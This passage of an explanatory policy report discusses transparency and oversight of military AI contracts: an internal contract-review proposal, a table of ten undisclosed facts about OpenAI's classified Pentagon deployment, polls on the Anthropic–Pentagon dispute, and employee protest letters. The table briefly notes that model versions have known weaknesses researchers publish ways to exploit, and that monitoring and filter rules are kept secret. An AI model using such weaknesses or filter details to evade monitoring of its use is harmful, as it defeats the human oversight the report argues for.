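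Congressional committees can publish detailed findings about secret programmes. In December 2014 the Senate intelligence committee released a summary of more than 500 pages from its investigation of the CIA's interrogation programme. But this was years after the interrogations had ended, and a similar delay would leave the public unaware for years of mistakes an AI model is making now.

It would probably work best to publish yearly counts and a contract register, and to give individual cases to the committees. The Pentagon would have to produce most of the figures, so an inspector general would need to check them.

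*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, by a researcher who had left Google DeepMind, proposes another form of partial disclosure, made to employees. A seven-person body inside the company would check government contracts against two standards, one on human control over the use of force and one on untargeted profiling. The body could not block a contract, but a yearly report to the company's AI staff would state how many times the chief executive had overruled its findings. Managers could not change the body without giving 30 days' notice and disclosing any unresolved findings. For work covered by the standard on human control, a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides would verify compliance.

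The design cleverly makes overruling the reviewers embarrassing without revealing an operation. Its main weakness is that the public would get no report, and legal privilege would cover the body's deliberations, so people suing the company could not demand them. According to the proposal, no major cloud provider has adopted anything comparable.

### Ten facts about OpenAI's classified deployment

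OpenAI has published more about its classified deployment than most developers have about theirs, which makes it a useful test case. The table lists ten facts that would help an outsider judge the deployment. It also shows what publishing the missing parts might reveal.

| Fact | Is it public? | Risk in publishing the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer and type of network | Yes: the Pentagon, on classified networks | None |
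| 2. Exact model versions | No | Some, because versions have known weaknesses |
| 3. Commands and agencies with access | Partly: OpenAI says the intelligence agencies are excluded | Some, for small or secret units |
| 4. Main categories of actual use | No: "all lawful purposes" describes only what is allowed | Little, if the categories are broad |
| 5. Full wording of the limits | Partly: OpenAI quoted several clauses | Little |
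| 6. Exceptions to the limits | No | Little for a yearly count; more for named units |
| 7. Test results compared with the public model | No | Little for overall rates; more for a list of refusals |
| 8. Who monitors use, and who can stop it | Partly: OpenAI described its role, but the government redacted the "System Oversight" section | Little for who is responsible; more for filter rules |
| 9. Number of users and requests | No | Little for yearly bands; more for monthly figures |
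| 10. Suspected violations and serious errors | No | Little for yearly counts; more for unfixed flaws |

One of the ten facts is fully public, three are partly public and six are not public. Nearly all the public information describes the agreement or the plan for carrying it out. None of the four facts about what happened afterwards (the fourth, sixth, ninth and tenth) is public.

The Pentagon could publish a useful version of most of these facts at little risk. The second is the hardest to publish safely, because researchers often publish ways to fool specific model versions. The Pentagon could tell inspectors the version and tell the public only how old the model is. OpenAI could probably publish the fifth without revealing operational secrets, although it might need the Pentagon's agreement. Readers could then check OpenAI's assurance to The Intercept that the signed contract contains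 its red lines.

### What the public thinks

The main polls on the dispute asked who should control military AI. Their headline results do not cover who should be told about it.

| Poll (2026) | Sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult for ITIF, 25 February | 1,976 adults | Companies may restrict uses, or must give the military full access | 53% to 29% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March | 1,541 registered voters | The company decides, the two sides compromise, or the military may use any important US technology | 42%, 23% and 17% |
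| Change Research, same poll | Same | Side with Anthropic, or with Hegseth and the Pentagon | 47% to 31% |

The first result comes from *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, and the others come from Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026). The company and the military each got less support when pollsters offered a compromise, although the samples also differed. Some people who appeared to support one side may therefore prefer negotiation.

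Naming Hegseth probably affected the answers too. In Change Research's poll, Republicans sided with him over Anthropic by 62% to 14%, and Democrats sided with Anthropic by 78% to 4%. When ITIF asked about companies in general, 43% of Republicans supported the companies' right to set limits. Change Research also told people that Anthropic's rules were meant to prevent misuse and that Hegseth wanted support "without conditions", which may have helped Anthropic.

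Advocacy groups that favour limits commissioned two other polls. In Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026), 53% of voters said the government should not be able to compel companies to provide "unrestricted access" for military operations. In Rocco's *New Poll* (2026), 75% of 2,200 adults surveyed agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. The Pentagon says it agrees with that principle, so the second result is weak evidence for either side in the dispute.

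ITIF's survey question about trust is the most relevant to the argument over independent assessment. Respondents' most common choice for whom to trust with decisions about AI was an independent scientific or ethics board, but only 22% chose it. The military and AI companies got 14% each, and a quarter of respondents weren't sure. More than half had heard little or nothing about the Anthropic dispute, so these opinions could easily change.

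### What the companies' employees asked for

Employees' letters have more to do with disclosure. The Decoder reported that in February more than 100 Google AI employees asked the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two limits that Anthropic wanted. The open letter about divided companies started with about 175 signatories from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI, and later had hundreds. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* reported that a separate coalition asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to reject the Pentagon's demands and to give workers "transparency about contracts" with immigration agencies.

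In April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, urged their chief executive to refuse all classified work. "Classified workloads are by definition opaque," one organiser said in AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The signatories feared that harmful uses might occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to The Next Web. Google was then proposing contract limits, which the employees considered unenforceable.

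The letters are evidence that some people who understand the technology, including senior managers, did not trust limits they could not check. They can't show what most employees think, because the signatories chose to take part and Google's parent company employs well over 150,000 people.

Google signed its classified agreement anyway. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had worked on electricity grids, stopped work the day after the announcement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October. Disclosure would probably not have changed her mind. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she objected to helping a company whose technology would make it easier to "escalate the brutality of war".
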